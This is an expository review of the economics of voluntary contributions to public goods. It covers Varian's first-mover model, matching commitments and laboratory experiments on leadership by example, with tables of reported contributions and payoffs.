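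Both members would like to make such an offer, and Varian turns this into a game with two stages. Each member first sets the rate at which it will subsidise the other's contributions, and then both contribute simultaneously. Subsidising the other member is cheaper than contributing directly as long as the two rates add up to less than 1, so they keep rising until they reach that point. Two equal members each pay half of the other's costs. Each unit then costs its giver half as much, and the total doubles from 10 to 20, the efficient amount. (With three or more members, everyone would like somebody else to do the subsidising, so Varian has one member set the rate at which a second subsidises a third.)

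When benefits are unequal, the outcome is still efficient, but not everyone gains. With values of 10 and 5, contributions total 15, of which the keener member pays two thirds and the other pays one third. Compared with simultaneous giving, the keener member's payoff rises from 13.0 to 17.1, while the other's falls from 11.5 to 8.5 because that member no longer gets the public good free.

*Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman, 1978) proposed a similar game in which members announce how much they will add to the public good for each unit that others give. A later version, *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman, 1982), explains the advantage of matching in terms of prices. If a follower cuts its gift by half a unit for each unit the leader gives, the leader has to pay 2 units to raise the total by 1. If the follower instead matches each unit, the leader pays only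 half a unit for the same increase.

Guttman's 1982 model covers only identical members. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) studies two countries that can differ in wealth and tastes. Its formulas also apply to the earlier example in which two members with the same tastes have 60 and 40.

| Arrangement | Rich member gives | Poor member gives | Total | Rich member's payoff | Poor member's payoff |
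|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give simultaneously | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Rich member gives first, without conditions | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35.4 | 25 |
| Rich member offers to match | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Each offers to match the other | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38.7 | 31.6 |
| Rich member gives 18 if the poor one gives 32, otherwise nothing | 18 | 32 | 50 | 45.8 | 20 |

Two-way matching achieves the efficient total of 50. The rich member adds 1.5 units for each unit the poor member gives, and the poor member adds two thirds of a unit for each unit the rich member gives. A one-way match by the rich member achieves only 40, but that is still much more than the 25 from an unconditional first gift.

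All of these arrangements leave the poor member worse off than simultaneous giving does, because the rich member pays for most of the good when both give at once. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) also finds that a one-way match benefits the member who offers it and harms the one who receives it, unless a further commitment protects the recipient. The same happens when only the poor member offers to match. The poor member then gives 5 and the rich member gives 30, which raises the poor member's payoff to 35 and lowers the rich member's slightly, to 32.4.

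The last row of the table is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the poor member refuses, it has to fund the good alone and its payoff is 20, so the rich member can demand 32 of the poor member's 40 units and leave it with that same payoff. If a refusal would instead return both members to simultaneous giving, the rich member has to offer the poor one a payoff of at least 33.3. The rich member then gives about 32 units and asks for about 18. Total contributions are still 50 and the rich member's payoff is 37.3, so it gains compared with simultaneous giving, without hurting the poor member.

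Both versions of this offer need enforcement. Under the harsher one, once the poor member has given 32, the rich member would rather give 14 than the promised 18. The threat to give nothing is not believable either, because if the poor member refused and gave 20, the rich member would want to add 20. Neighbouring firms could sign a contract, but Boadway and colleagues are interested in countries, which have no government above them to enforce one. They note that countries have broken promises of aid.

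Guttman argues that repetition can take the place of a contract. A member who breaks a promise saves money once, but the others won't believe its next offer. This is more plausible for annual dredging than for a flood wall that the firms build only once. Guttman's *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* reports a laboratory test in which people gave more when others gave more, contrary to the standard theory. That supports the idea of matching, although conditional cooperators would behave the same way without any strategic reason.

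For a one-way match to work, the rich member has to convince the poor one that it will add no more than the match. In the 60/40 example, if the poor member gives 20, the rich one wants to keep its promise, because adding 20 is also its best response. But if the poor member gave only 10, the rich member would owe 10 and want to give 25. A poor member who expected that would give nothing and let the rich one pay 30.

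## Do people exploit the first move as Varian predicted?

In the laboratory, leaders do give less when they go first, and the total can fall as a result. But they seldom free ride completely, and they don't earn more by leading. This is largely because many followers will give up some of their own money rather than pay for a leader who gave little.

Economists have tested Varian's game, including its diminishing returns, on pairs of students playing for cash.

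### Partners who are nearly alike

*What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund, 2002) reports an experiment at the University of Wisconsin in which pairs of students could buy units of a public good at 10 cents each. They played 14 rounds with changing partners. Acting alone, the keener member of each pair would do best to buy 9 units and the other member 8. If both choose simultaneously, the keener member should buy all 9 units and earn 35 cents. If the keener member goes first, that member should buy nothing, leave the partner to buy 8 units, and earn $1.14. Going first should therefore earn the keener member 79 cents more per round and lower the total by only one unit.

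The students shared the cost much more evenly than Varian predicted. In simultaneous play, each member bought a little over 4 units on average, for a total of 8.55. When the keener member led, leaders bought 3.1 units and followers 4.0, for a total of 7.15. Leaders tried to exploit their position early on, but the gap between the two games then narrowed, and in the last five rounds the totals were 7.16 in simultaneous play and 6.55 when the keener member led.

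Andreoni and colleagues see no support for Varian's prediction in this experiment, while Itaya and colleagues cite it as confirming the prediction. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a *p*-value of 0.10 for the difference in totals over all rounds and 0.80 for the last five. Every simultaneous session had a higher overall total than every sequential one, and 0.10 is the lowest two-sided value their test can produce with three sessions of each game. With so few sessions, the test could easily miss a difference in the last rounds as small as the one the model predicted.

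Leaders bought nothing in 27% of the sequential games. In 31% of those games, the follower bought nothing either, and both earned nothing. A follower who bought nothing in response gave up 35 cents to deprive the leader of $1.14. In the 24 cases where a leader bought 8 units or more, the median follower added nothing.

Andreoni and colleagues also ran a version in which only the larger of the two purchases counted. Similarly, if the refinery and the boatyard each bought a flood siren, only the louder one would be useful. If the leader bought nothing, the follower faced the same choice as before, between earning 35 cents by buying 8 units and earning nothing by refusing. Yet followers refused only 11% of the time. In the last five rounds, 61% of these games ended exactly as predicted, compared with 17% of the ordinary sequential games.

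The difference seems to depend on what the leader could have done instead. Two firms can split the cost of a wall, but buying a second, quieter siren wastes money. A leader who buys no siren therefore hasn't turned down a fairer arrangement, so the follower has less to resent. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people judge an outcome partly by the available alternatives, which a theory based only on final earnings can't explain.

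### A partner who gains much more

When partners are nearly alike, the obvious fair solution is for each to give the same amount. Such partners also provide a weak test of Varian's result, because the order of moves should hardly change the total. Gächter and colleagues made the partners more unequal, so that the predicted fall in the total was larger and the fair solution was harder to see.

They recruited 192 students in Nottingham to play the two 17-token games they had designed. Each student played one of the games for 15 rounds, always in the same role and order but with changing partners. Acting alone, the high beneficiary would give 15 tokens in both games, while the low beneficiary would give 6 under moderate inequality and 2 under greater inequality. Students were paid for one randomly chosen round and earned £12.69 on average.

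| Inequality and order | High beneficiary gave | Low beneficiary gave | Total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, simultaneous | 10.5 | 3.8 | 14.3 | 15 |
| Moderate, low beneficiary first | 9.4 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 15 |
| Moderate, high beneficiary first | 7.7 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 6 |
| Greater, simultaneous | 12.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 15 |
| Greater, low beneficiary first | 10.2 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 15 |
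| Greater, high beneficiary first | 13.1 | 1.0 | 14.1 | 15 |

At moderate inequality, total contributions fell when the high beneficiary led, as Varian predicted, but by about 4 tokens instead of 9. His model also predicts that the low beneficiary will give more as a follower than in simultaneous play, but both members gave less, and about a third of the fall came from the low beneficiaries.

The fall in the total was consistent across groups. Each student played only with others in the same group of eight, so Gächter and colleagues treat each group as a single observation, with four groups for each order. Group averages ranged from 8.7 to 10.8 tokens per pair in the four groups where the high beneficiary led, and from 11.7 to 16.1 in the eight groups that played in the other two orders.

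The *p*-value for each comparison is 0.029, the smallest two-sided value possible with four groups a side, whether the test uses ranks or, as here, the totals themselves. There are 70 ways to divide eight groups into two sets of four, and only two of them put the four lowest totals in one set and the four highest in the other (2/70 ≈ 0.029). The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but with so few groups its size is much less certain.

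Unlike in the Wisconsin experiment, the difference lasted. In the final five rounds, the total was 8.4 tokens when the high beneficiary led, 12.6 in simultaneous play and 11.5 when the low beneficiary led. By then, however, one of the groups led by low beneficiaries had fallen to 8.7.

### Why leading didn't pay

At moderate inequality, the high beneficiary should earn 190 points more by leading than in simultaneous play. Instead, it earned 86 points less.

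| Order, moderate inequality | High beneficiary, predicted | High beneficiary, actual | Low beneficiary, predicted | Low beneficiary, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1,150 | 1,289 | 1,555 | 1,311 |
| Low beneficiary first | 1,150 | 1,293 | 1,555 | 1,269 |
| High beneficiary first | 1,340 | 1,203 | 890 | 1,228 |

A follower can, at little cost, leave a free-riding leader worse off than if they had contributed. Suppose the high beneficiary leads and gives nothing. A selfish follower gives 6 tokens and earns 890 points, and the leader earns 1,340. If the follower gives only 3 tokens, they earn 875, a loss of 15 points (15 pence), but the leader earns 1,110, which is less than the 1,150 available from giving 15 tokens. If the follower gives nothing, they lose 40 points and the leader loses 490, compared with when the follower gives 6.

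Gächter and colleagues call it punishment when a follower gives less than the best response and reward when the follower gives more. They report the following shares for three of the four sequential games.

| Sequential game | Follower punished | Follower gave best response | Follower rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate inequality, high beneficiary first | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| Moderate inequality, low beneficiary first | 49% | 25% | 26% |
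| Greater inequality, low beneficiary first | 32% | 41% | 27% |

The 9% rate of punishment looks too low to explain why leading wasn't profitable. But followers punish by giving less than their best response, so they can punish only when that response is more than zero. Once the high beneficiary has given 6 tokens, a selfish low beneficiary gives nothing, and an angry one can't give less. Many leaders gave more than 6. Punishment was concentrated where it was possible and most deserved, with 65% of it following first gifts of 0, 1 or 2 tokens.

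One group of eight gives an idea of what a determined free rider could earn. In the last five rounds, two of its four leaders gave nothing, while the other two gave 15 tokens on average. The followers gave just under 2 tokens per game. Even if all of those tokens went to the leaders who gave nothing, those leaders received less than 4 per game instead of the predicted 6. They therefore earned at most about 1,180 points, compared with the 1,150 they could have earned by giving 15.

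Leaders' own gifts also held down their earnings. In an earlier version of the paper, Gächter and colleagues say that punishment led leaders to give more than they otherwise would have. That is plausible, but some leaders may just have wanted to be fair, and the design doesn't separate these motives. It is also unclear whether followers meant their low gifts as punishment. Some of these gifts could have been mistakes, but they became more common as the students gained experience, when mistakes would probably have become rarer.

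### When the leader carries the burden

When inequality is greater, the high beneficiary should contribute everything, whatever the order of moves. Total contributions were indeed similar in every order, at about 14 tokens, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

The order of moves still affected how much each player gave. When the low beneficiary led, it gave 4.2 tokens on average, although the predicted contribution was zero. When the high beneficiary led, it gave 13.1 tokens and the low beneficiary gave 1.0. In the last five rounds these figures were 13.7 and 0.4, close to the predicted 15 and 0.

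Here, both roles earned less when they went first. The high beneficiary earned 1,164 points as leader and 1,321 as follower. The low beneficiary earned 1,219 as leader and 1,373 as follower.

Fairness depended on who moved last. If the low beneficiary leads and gives nothing, the high beneficiary can give 10 tokens instead of 15. This lowers the high beneficiary's payoff by 35 points and the low beneficiary's by 170. A low beneficiary who expects this has a selfish reason to give something at the start.

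If the high beneficiary leads and gives 15 tokens, the low beneficiary does best to give nothing. A fairer result would require a gift from the low beneficiary, and a gift of 3 tokens would lower their payoff by 70 points and raise the high beneficiary's by 130. Few students made such gifts. The leader couldn't get the low beneficiary to contribute by giving less either, because the low beneficiary would do best to add nothing to any total above 2 tokens. People in both experiments were much more willing to punish a stingy leader than to reward a generous one.

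This is a problem for anyone who hopes to lead by example in a group like the one on the river. If the refinery goes first and pays for nearly the whole wall, the bakery probably won't contribute out of gratitude. If the bakery had to decide first, it might pay a little to avoid annoying the refinery.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to compare with Varian's game. Gächter and colleagues consider Soetevent's field experiment in Dutch Baptist churches the closest comparison. These churches usually take collections in closed bags. When they used open baskets, which let people see what others had given before them, offerings for causes outside the parish were higher. This is the opposite of what Varian's model suggests. But an open basket also lets neighbours see each person's gift, and embarrassment could have raised the offerings even if nobody cared about the order of giving.

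### Who chooses to go first?

The experimenters decided who led in these games. Outside the laboratory, members often decide this themselves, and the harmful order matters only if the high beneficiary moves first.

Nosenzo and Sefton studied this choice with the payoffs from the moderate-inequality version, using two timing games that Hamilton and Slutsky devised in 1990. In the observable delay game, each member commits to moving early or late, then learns the other's choice before deciding how much to give. In the action commitment game, a member can either commit early to an amount, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or wait to see what the other does.

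With selfish members, observable delay should avoid the harm. If the high beneficiary moves early, the low beneficiary should too, because it earns 1,555 points in simultaneous play and only 890 as a follower. If the high beneficiary moves late, the low beneficiary earns 1,555 whether it moves early or late. Moving early therefore never hurts the low beneficiary, so the high beneficiary never leads alone.

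Under action commitment, the low beneficiary has no such reason to move early. If the high beneficiary waits, the low beneficiary free-rides whether it commits to giving nothing or also waits. If the high beneficiary has committed to giving nothing, a low beneficiary that waited can still give 6 tokens and earn 890, while one that also committed to nothing would earn 850. Waiting is therefore safer. The high beneficiary can foresee this and commit to giving nothing, so the total falls to 6.

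The students behaved similarly under both rules and seldom ended up in the harmful order. When they did, contributions were lower, as Nosenzo and Sefton had predicted. Most games under each rule became simultaneous, because both members chose the late move under observable delay or waited under action commitment.

The actual earnings at moderate inequality suggest why. A high beneficiary would have earned more by choosing late than by leading, whether its partner chose early (1,293 points instead of 1,289) or late (1,289 instead of 1,203). A low beneficiary whose partner chose late would also have earned slightly more by choosing late (1,311 instead of 1,269). Some of these differences are tiny.

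Nosenzo and Sefton added a dislike of unequal earnings to the model and found that both members might then delay. But this version allows many more outcomes than the one with selfish members, so the students' delays are only weak evidence for it.

People may also be reluctant to commit early for reasons unrelated to public goods. In *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), students played two competing firms that could fix their output early or wait. The predicted pattern, with one firm leading and the other following, was extremely rare. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005), similar firms made a binding choice between producing early and late. Theory predicted that both would choose early, but a substantial share chose late.

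In these experiments, two members who both waited could still contribute at the same time in the second period, and waiting cost them nothing. But if two firms each wait for the other to start building a flood wall, the river may rise before either starts.

### Choosing when incomes differ

The members of Nosenzo and Sefton's groups differed in how much they gained from the public good. Itaya and colleagues tested their own theory, in which members differ in income, on 110 students at Hokkaido University. In each of ten rounds, each student had a new partner, and the computer randomly divided ten tokens between the two. Both then chose whether to lead or follow.

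Members with similar incomes should both choose to lead. But when the split was 6/4 or closer, both did so in only 20% of games, compared with 29% when the split was more unequal. Students with more tokens were generally more likely to follow, although those with nine of the ten tended to lead.

Women chose to lead somewhat less often than men, although the statistical evidence for this difference is modest. Itaya and colleagues suggest that leading may feel risky when one doesn't know what the other member will choose.

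Their theory was better at predicting gifts. Pairs gave an average of 3.47 tokens in simultaneous games and 3.31 in sequential ones, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. With an equal split and divisible tokens, the payoffs imply a larger fall, from about 3.1 to 2.4. But the observed averages include every split, even very unequal ones where the order shouldn't matter, so the observed difference should be smaller. The pairs also chose their own order, so those who gave in sequence may have differed in other ways from those who gave simultaneously.

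These results come from a 2018 working paper. In the version published in *The Canadian Journal of Economics* in 2023, Itaya and colleagues report that the experiment supported most of their timing predictions, provided that participants had enough time to learn what their choices led to. The need for learning is plausible, since with nine possible splits and ten rounds, a student in the earlier design would have met any particular split only about once. But this limits the prediction to people who have faced the same choice many times, which neighbours deciding on a flood wall usually haven't.

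Members in all these games knew what the public good was worth to them. Itaya and colleagues note that in another experiment, where some donors didn't know the good's quality, most pairs chose to contribute in sequence. A follower who expects to learn from the first gift has less reason to resent going second, and an informed leader has more reason to go first.

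## How closely do followers copy a leader in groups of equals?

When all members have the same amount of money and the same return, followers give on average about four fifths as much as their leader. Groups with a leader usually give more than groups without one, but followers get most of the benefit.

This evidence comes mainly from the linear public goods game, where selfish followers have no reason to copy in a single round. Followers who copy may want to be fair, hope to keep the leader giving in later rounds, or think the leader knows something they don't.

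### What a leader adds

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2024) pooled the original data from 14 experiments in which groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds and did not choose their own leader. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, which gave 369 groups to compare. Ten of these 11 experiments gave every member the same return.

Groups without a leader contributed 38% of their tokens, and groups with one contributed 51%. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%, so followers gave about 80% as much as leaders. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, reports a ratio of 79%.

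The effect of a leader varied a good deal between experiments. Contributions were higher with a leader in eight of the 12 comparisons and up to about 8 percentage points lower in the other four. In one Hamburg experiment, which included 80 of the 369 groups, contributions rose from 24% to 50% with a leader. Without that experiment, the average increase drops from about 13 points to about 9.

Contributions fell by about one point per round in groups without a leader and by roughly half a point less in groups with one, so the gap widened. This widening also depends on the Hamburg experiment, and without it the gap neither clearly widens nor closes. Leaders cut their contributions no faster than followers did.

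Leaders seem to matter less in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that a leader adds about 17 points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and almost nothing in a group of six. Followers also copy the leader less closely in larger groups. But only two of the experiments used groups of six, and those groups gave 68% and 77% without a leader, so a leader had less room to raise contributions.

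### What imperfect copying costs the leader

Every member receives the same amount from the public good, so a leader who gives more than the followers earns less than they do. The table applies the average contributions to a group of four in which each member has 20 tokens and each token contributed pays every member 0.4.

| | Tokens given | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a group without a leader | 7.6 | 24.5 |
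| Leader | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The leader earns about the same as they would have in a group without a leader, and each follower earns about two tokens more. These figures are only illustrative, because the averages come from groups with different sizes and returns, but they fit Eichenseer's finding that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group.

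A leader can still profit from giving more. Each token given costs the leader 0.6 tokens, and each token a follower adds in response brings 0.4 back, so the leader gains if each of the three followers adds more than half a token. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, an extra token from the leader was associated with about 0.68 more from each follower, which would leave the leader about 0.2 tokens better off. The followers' true response may be smaller, because leaders tend to give about what they expect their followers to give, and part of the association may come from leaders adjusting to followers.

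Eisenkopf and Kölpin add a dislike of being left behind. In their model, each member gives everything or nothing. Suppose a share *x* of followers always gives nothing and the rest copy the leader. The group has *N* members, the marginal per capita return is *q*, and α measures how much a leader who gives would mind if every follower kept everything. The leader then gives if

*x* < (*qN* − 1)/(α + *q*(*N* − 1)).

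In a group of four with a return of 0.4, a leader with an α of zero gives if fewer than half of the followers are free riders. With an α of 0.8, the limit is 30%, which is about the share of students who gave nothing in every case in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. So a selfish leader in such a group should give everything, while one who hates being taken advantage of might well hold back.

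Even a leader who gains by giving would do better if someone else led. Eichenseer finds that only a small proportion of members are willing to lead. *Endogenous Leadership* suggests that some do so because leading may bring status or because they like to feel they have influenced their group.

### Does the leader inform followers or win their goodwill?

In most of these experiments, everyone knew what a token was worth, so the leader had no information to pass on. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, varied what followers knew. They put 192 students in Nottingham into pairs that changed every round for 18 rounds. Each student could keep 40 pence or give it up, in which case both members of the pair received 0, 30 or 60 pence. The three amounts were equally likely, and the leader always knew which one applied. The follower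 also knew in half of the sessions. In half of those sessions, and in half of the others, the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing.

At 60 pence giving pays for itself, and at 0 it is pointless. At 30 pence the giver loses 10 pence and the partner gains 30, so together they earn the most if both give, but each earns more by keeping the money.

A follower who doesn't know the amount expects 30 pence on average, which is less than 40, and should keep the money. But if the leader gives when the amount is either 30 or 60 pence, a follower who sees a gift expects 45 pence on average and should give too. A leader who knows the amount is 30 pence therefore earns 60 pence by giving and 40 by keeping the money. Like the leader in Komai and colleagues' model, this leader persuades the follower by revealing only part of what the leader knows.

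The students behaved much like this. The table shows how often they gave when the return was 30 pence.

| Who knew the return | Leader, choice hidden | Leader, choice visible | Follower, leader's choice hidden | Follower, leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 15% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Both | 16% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the return, followers gave 81% of the time after the leader gave and 8% of the time after the leader kept the money. When followers could see the leader's choice, the average number of gifts per session rose from 77 to 117 over all rounds, and both leaders and followers earned more.

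When both leader and follower knew the return, there were 87 gifts per session if the leader's choice was hidden and 81 if it was visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a return of 30 pence, a third of followers reciprocated a leader's gift even though it cost them 10 pence, and none gave after the leader had kept the money. But a leader only breaks even if a third of followers respond, and about three quarters of leaders gave nothing. Their followers gave nothing either, although some would have given if they hadn't seen the leader's choice.

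*After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005) reports an earlier experiment with 144 students, in which some pairs voted on whether the uninformed player would see the informed player's choice. Both had to agree, and in most cases they did. When they agreed, they gave slightly more than pairs whose order the experimenters had fixed, though the difference could be chance. Pairs that failed to agree gave less than pairs told to choose simultaneously. A vote against going in sequence may have made the partner less willing to give, or less cooperative people may have been more likely to vote that way. The 2007 paper reuses some of these data, so the two papers are not independent evidence for signalling.

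In *Leadership in Teams*, Meidinger and Villeval also gave leaders private information, but found that reciprocity mattered more than signalling. Potters and colleagues, who found the opposite, point to several differences between the experiments. When only the leader knows the return, their own game has a single equilibrium, in which the pair earns as much as possible and shares the earnings equally. Meidinger and Villeval's game is more complicated and has several equilibria, none of them efficient or equal. Its players also met repeatedly, which gave them more reason to return favours.

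These explanations are plausible, although neither experiment tests them separately. Repetition could also explain why leaders raised contributions in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's meta-analysis but not in the Nottingham sessions where both players knew the return. Groups in the meta-analysis stayed together, so a leader who gave generously could hope for a response over many rounds, whereas partners in Nottingham changed every round.

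Meidinger and Villeval also tested leading by sacrifice. A leader who gave up money conveyed the truth if the money was lost, but not if the follower received it. In Hermalin's theory, either kind of sacrifice can persuade followers. Gratitude may explain the difference. If followers repay a gift with more effort, a leader has reason to give one even when the news is bad, so followers learn less from the gift.

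### What followers expect of one another

A leader's gift can also change what followers expect from the rest of the group. Gächter and Renner (2014) studied this in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* with 96 students in Erfurt. The students played ten rounds in 24 groups of four, and half of the groups had a randomly chosen leader. In each round, followers saw the leader's gift and then guessed the average gift of the other two followers, earning more for accurate guesses.

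Students with the same expectations gave the same amount whether or not they had a leader. Leaders influenced giving by changing those expectations, most of all in the first round. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to other followers' earlier contributions than to the leader's current one.

A leader who starts with a small gift therefore finds it hard to make up for it later. Suppose the refinery pays little towards the first year's dredging, and the boatyard and the bakery do the same. Even if the refinery pays generously in the second year, the boatyard's owner may remember how little the bakery paid and expect it to pay little again.

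Leaders did not raise contributions in Erfurt, where groups gave 48% of their tokens with a leader and 51% without one. Random selection may help to explain this. It made some people leaders who would not have chosen to set a generous example, and a poor start could affect the whole group for several rounds.

Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information on Own Social Value*, asked whether people give because of what they think others will do or expect of them, or because they have absorbed a norm about how someone like them behaves. To separate the two, the experimenters privately told some participants whether a test had classified them as "pro-social" or "pro-self". Nobody else learned the result, so it should not change what others expected, but it might change how much a person thought someone like them should give.

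The information did not affect contributions. This is fairly weak evidence against the second explanation, because participants may have ignored the label. Contributions were highest when the leader was pro-social.

Chai (2022), *Information on social value orientation and cooperation in public goods games*, describes an earlier version of the study, in which 342 people in Britain took part online. Each stated how much they would give as a leader, and how much they would give as a follower for each amount the leader might give. Among those who received no label, pro-self people gave 9.4 out of 20 tokens as leaders, and pro-social people gave about 3 more.

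Most participants gave more as followers when the leader gave more, but only about 11% matched the leader exactly. If the leader gave all 20 tokens, participants would give between 12 and 18 on average, depending on how the test had classified them, how they had expected it to classify them, and what the experimenters had told them. These one-off contributions are close to those in groups that play repeatedly, where followers give about four fifths of what the leader gives.

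In another of Chai's experiments, leaders could describe themselves as pro-social in a message sent before followers chose. In the version that allowed lying, most pro-self leaders either claimed to be pro-social or hid their type. Followers gave more after a pro-social message, and they responded to its content rather than its credibility. In Hermalin's model, followers would ignore such a message when the leader had an obvious reason to lie.

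### Leaders who volunteer and leaders who can exclude

Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, compared several kinds of leader in groups of four students in Jena. Each member had 25 tokens per round, and each token contributed paid everyone in the group 0.4. Their figures for groups without a leader and for leaders who could exclude others come from an earlier experiment by Güth and co-authors. The table adds that experiment's result for ordinary leaders, as Eisenkopf and Kölpin report it.

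| Type of leader | Average gift in the first 16 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Same appointed leader throughout | 13.1 |
| Same leader throughout, who can reward one follower | 14.2 |
| Same leader throughout, who can exclude one follower | 20.8 |
| A volunteer in each round | 15.7 |
| Appointed leaders who change in the same order as the volunteers | 8.7 |
| Same leader throughout, who gives last | 10.9 |

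Leaders with the power to exclude saw everyone's contributions at the end of each round and could exclude one follower from the next round. That follower kept their 25 tokens but received nothing from the public good. Excluding someone also left the rest of the group with one fewer possible contributor. At the average contribution, a member of a group with such a leader earned about 37 tokens per round, so being excluded would have reduced their earnings by about a third.

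Contributions stayed high for all 16 rounds in groups whose leader could exclude followers, but declined in groups without a leader and in groups whose leader could only give rewards. Followers also came closer to matching the leader's contribution when the leader could exclude them. Leaders were more likely to exclude followers who had given much less than the leader, so followers had a selfish reason to copy.

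Groups could later vote on whether to keep their leader for the next four rounds, and any member could veto keeping the leader. Of the 14 groups, eight kept the leader in the first vote and nine in the second. Both among these groups and among those whose leaders gave rewards, the groups that had contributed least were the most likely to reject a leader.

Letting leaders reward followers did not reliably raise average contributions above those under an ordinary leader. A leader could give one follower 10 tokens, which cost each of the other members, including the leader, 2 tokens. A follower who received a reward contributed about 4 tokens more in the next round, but leaders gave fewer rewards over time.

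The most surprising comparison is between volunteers and appointed leaders. In one set of groups, anyone could volunteer to lead by contributing first within the first 60 seconds of a round, and somebody did in 97% of rounds. This is compatible with Eichenseer's finding that few people may be willing to lead, because a group needs only one volunteer at a time.

Rivas and Sutter then assigned leaders in other groups to match the pattern of volunteers. If the second member of a group had volunteered in round five, for example, the second member of the matching group had to go first in that round. Groups with volunteers gave almost 80% more than groups with assigned leaders, which gave no more than groups without a leader.

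Leaders gave first in both sets of groups, but followers gave more when the leader had volunteered than when the leader was appointed. Volunteers are probably more generous to begin with, and followers may also respond better to someone who chose to lead. The evidence fits the first explanation better. Volunteers gave more than appointed leaders, but the gap between leaders' and followers' gifts was about the same in both cases, so followers gave more largely because they had a more generous leader to copy.

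Güth and co-authors' appointed leaders raised contributions, so appointment alone can't explain why the unwilling leaders failed. Those appointed leaders kept the role throughout, while Rivas and Sutter changed theirs often. Eichenseer finds that frequent changes make leadership less effective. One reason may be that a leader who has the role for only one round has less time to benefit from setting a good example.

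Taking turns is not enough to raise contributions. In groups whose leader gave last, that leader could see what everyone else had given, but the others had no example to copy, and the group gave about as much as it would have without a leader.

A leader's example can also encourage wasteful contributions. *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups competed for a prize. Members paid to raise their own group's chances of winning, which lowered its rivals' chances, and groups tended to spend too much. Leaders mostly raised this spending further. Spending fell when leaders who set an example could talk to the leaders of rival groups, but overall, leaders did not solve the overspending.

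## What happens when the first mover is richer or gains more than the rest?

Followers give more when a richer leader gives more, but having such a leader often raises contributions only a little. One reason is that members of an unequal group can disagree about what following the example means.

In equal groups, followers give on average about 79% as much as their leader, whether measured in tokens or as a share of what each member has. In unequal groups, the two measures differ. Suppose a leader has 80 tokens, three followers have 20 each, and every token given returns 0.4 tokens to each member. The leader gives 20. A follower who thinks everyone should give the same amount gives all 20 of their tokens, while one who thinks everyone should give the same share gives 5. A follower who wants everyone to earn the same gives nothing, because the leader has kept 60 tokens and the follower has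 only 20.

| Leader gives (out of 80) | Follower who wants equal amounts | Follower who wants equal shares | Follower who wants equal earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 20 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

These followers give the same amount only if the leader gives everything or nothing. Their choice of rule also affects the leader's earnings. The leader would have 80 tokens if nobody gave. After giving 20, the leader earns 92 if the followers match the amount, 74 if they match the share and 68 if they give nothing. The leader gains from giving 20 only if each follower gives more than 10 tokens, half of what a follower has.

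### Groups with unequal wealth

Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, gave the members of each group different endowments and had one member contribute before the rest. Having a leader raised average contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments. When members didn't know how the endowments were distributed, the leader had almost no effect.

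This makes sense if followers judge a gift partly by what the giver could afford. A gift of 20 tokens might be everything a poor leader has or a quarter of what a rich one has, and a follower who can't tell which learns little from it. Such a follower also can't judge whether the other followers are doing their part. Hiding the leader's wealth only makes the gift harder to interpret, whereas in the models of informed leadership, followers sometimes did better when they knew less about the value of the project.

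Levati and colleagues also let some leaders exclude other members. Güth and co-authors' *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2007) had found that this power greatly increased contributions among equals, but Levati and colleagues found no significant increase in unequal groups. Perhaps leaders were unsure whom to exclude, because a follower who gives 5 of 20 tokens can seem either stingy or as generous as the leader, depending on whether contributions are judged by amount or by share of endowment.

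Members took turns leading, and the comparison between groups with and without a leader averages over rich and poor leaders, so it doesn't show whether rich leaders did better than poor ones.

### Rich leaders and poor leaders

*Setting an example* (Nockur, Nielsen and Pfattheicher, 2022) reports two studies with 1,325 participants in total. Each group had one leader and four followers, and leaders and followers could each be rich or poor. Participants decided how much they would give if the leader gave all, part or none of the leader's endowment.

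Followers gave most when a rich leader gave everything (80 out of 80 in the example), less when a poor leader gave everything (20 out of 20), and less again when a rich leader gave the same amount as the poor one (20 out of 80). So followers responded to both the amount the leader gave and its share of the leader's endowment. When the leader gave nothing, neither the leader's wealth nor the followers' own made a significant difference.

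In one of the two studies, when a poor leader gave everything, rich followers gave a significantly smaller share of their endowment than poor followers did. The gap was smaller when the leader was rich. This is roughly what one would expect if some rich followers matched the amount the leader gave, since matching a gift of 20 tokens takes a quarter of a rich follower's 80 tokens and all of a poor follower's 20.

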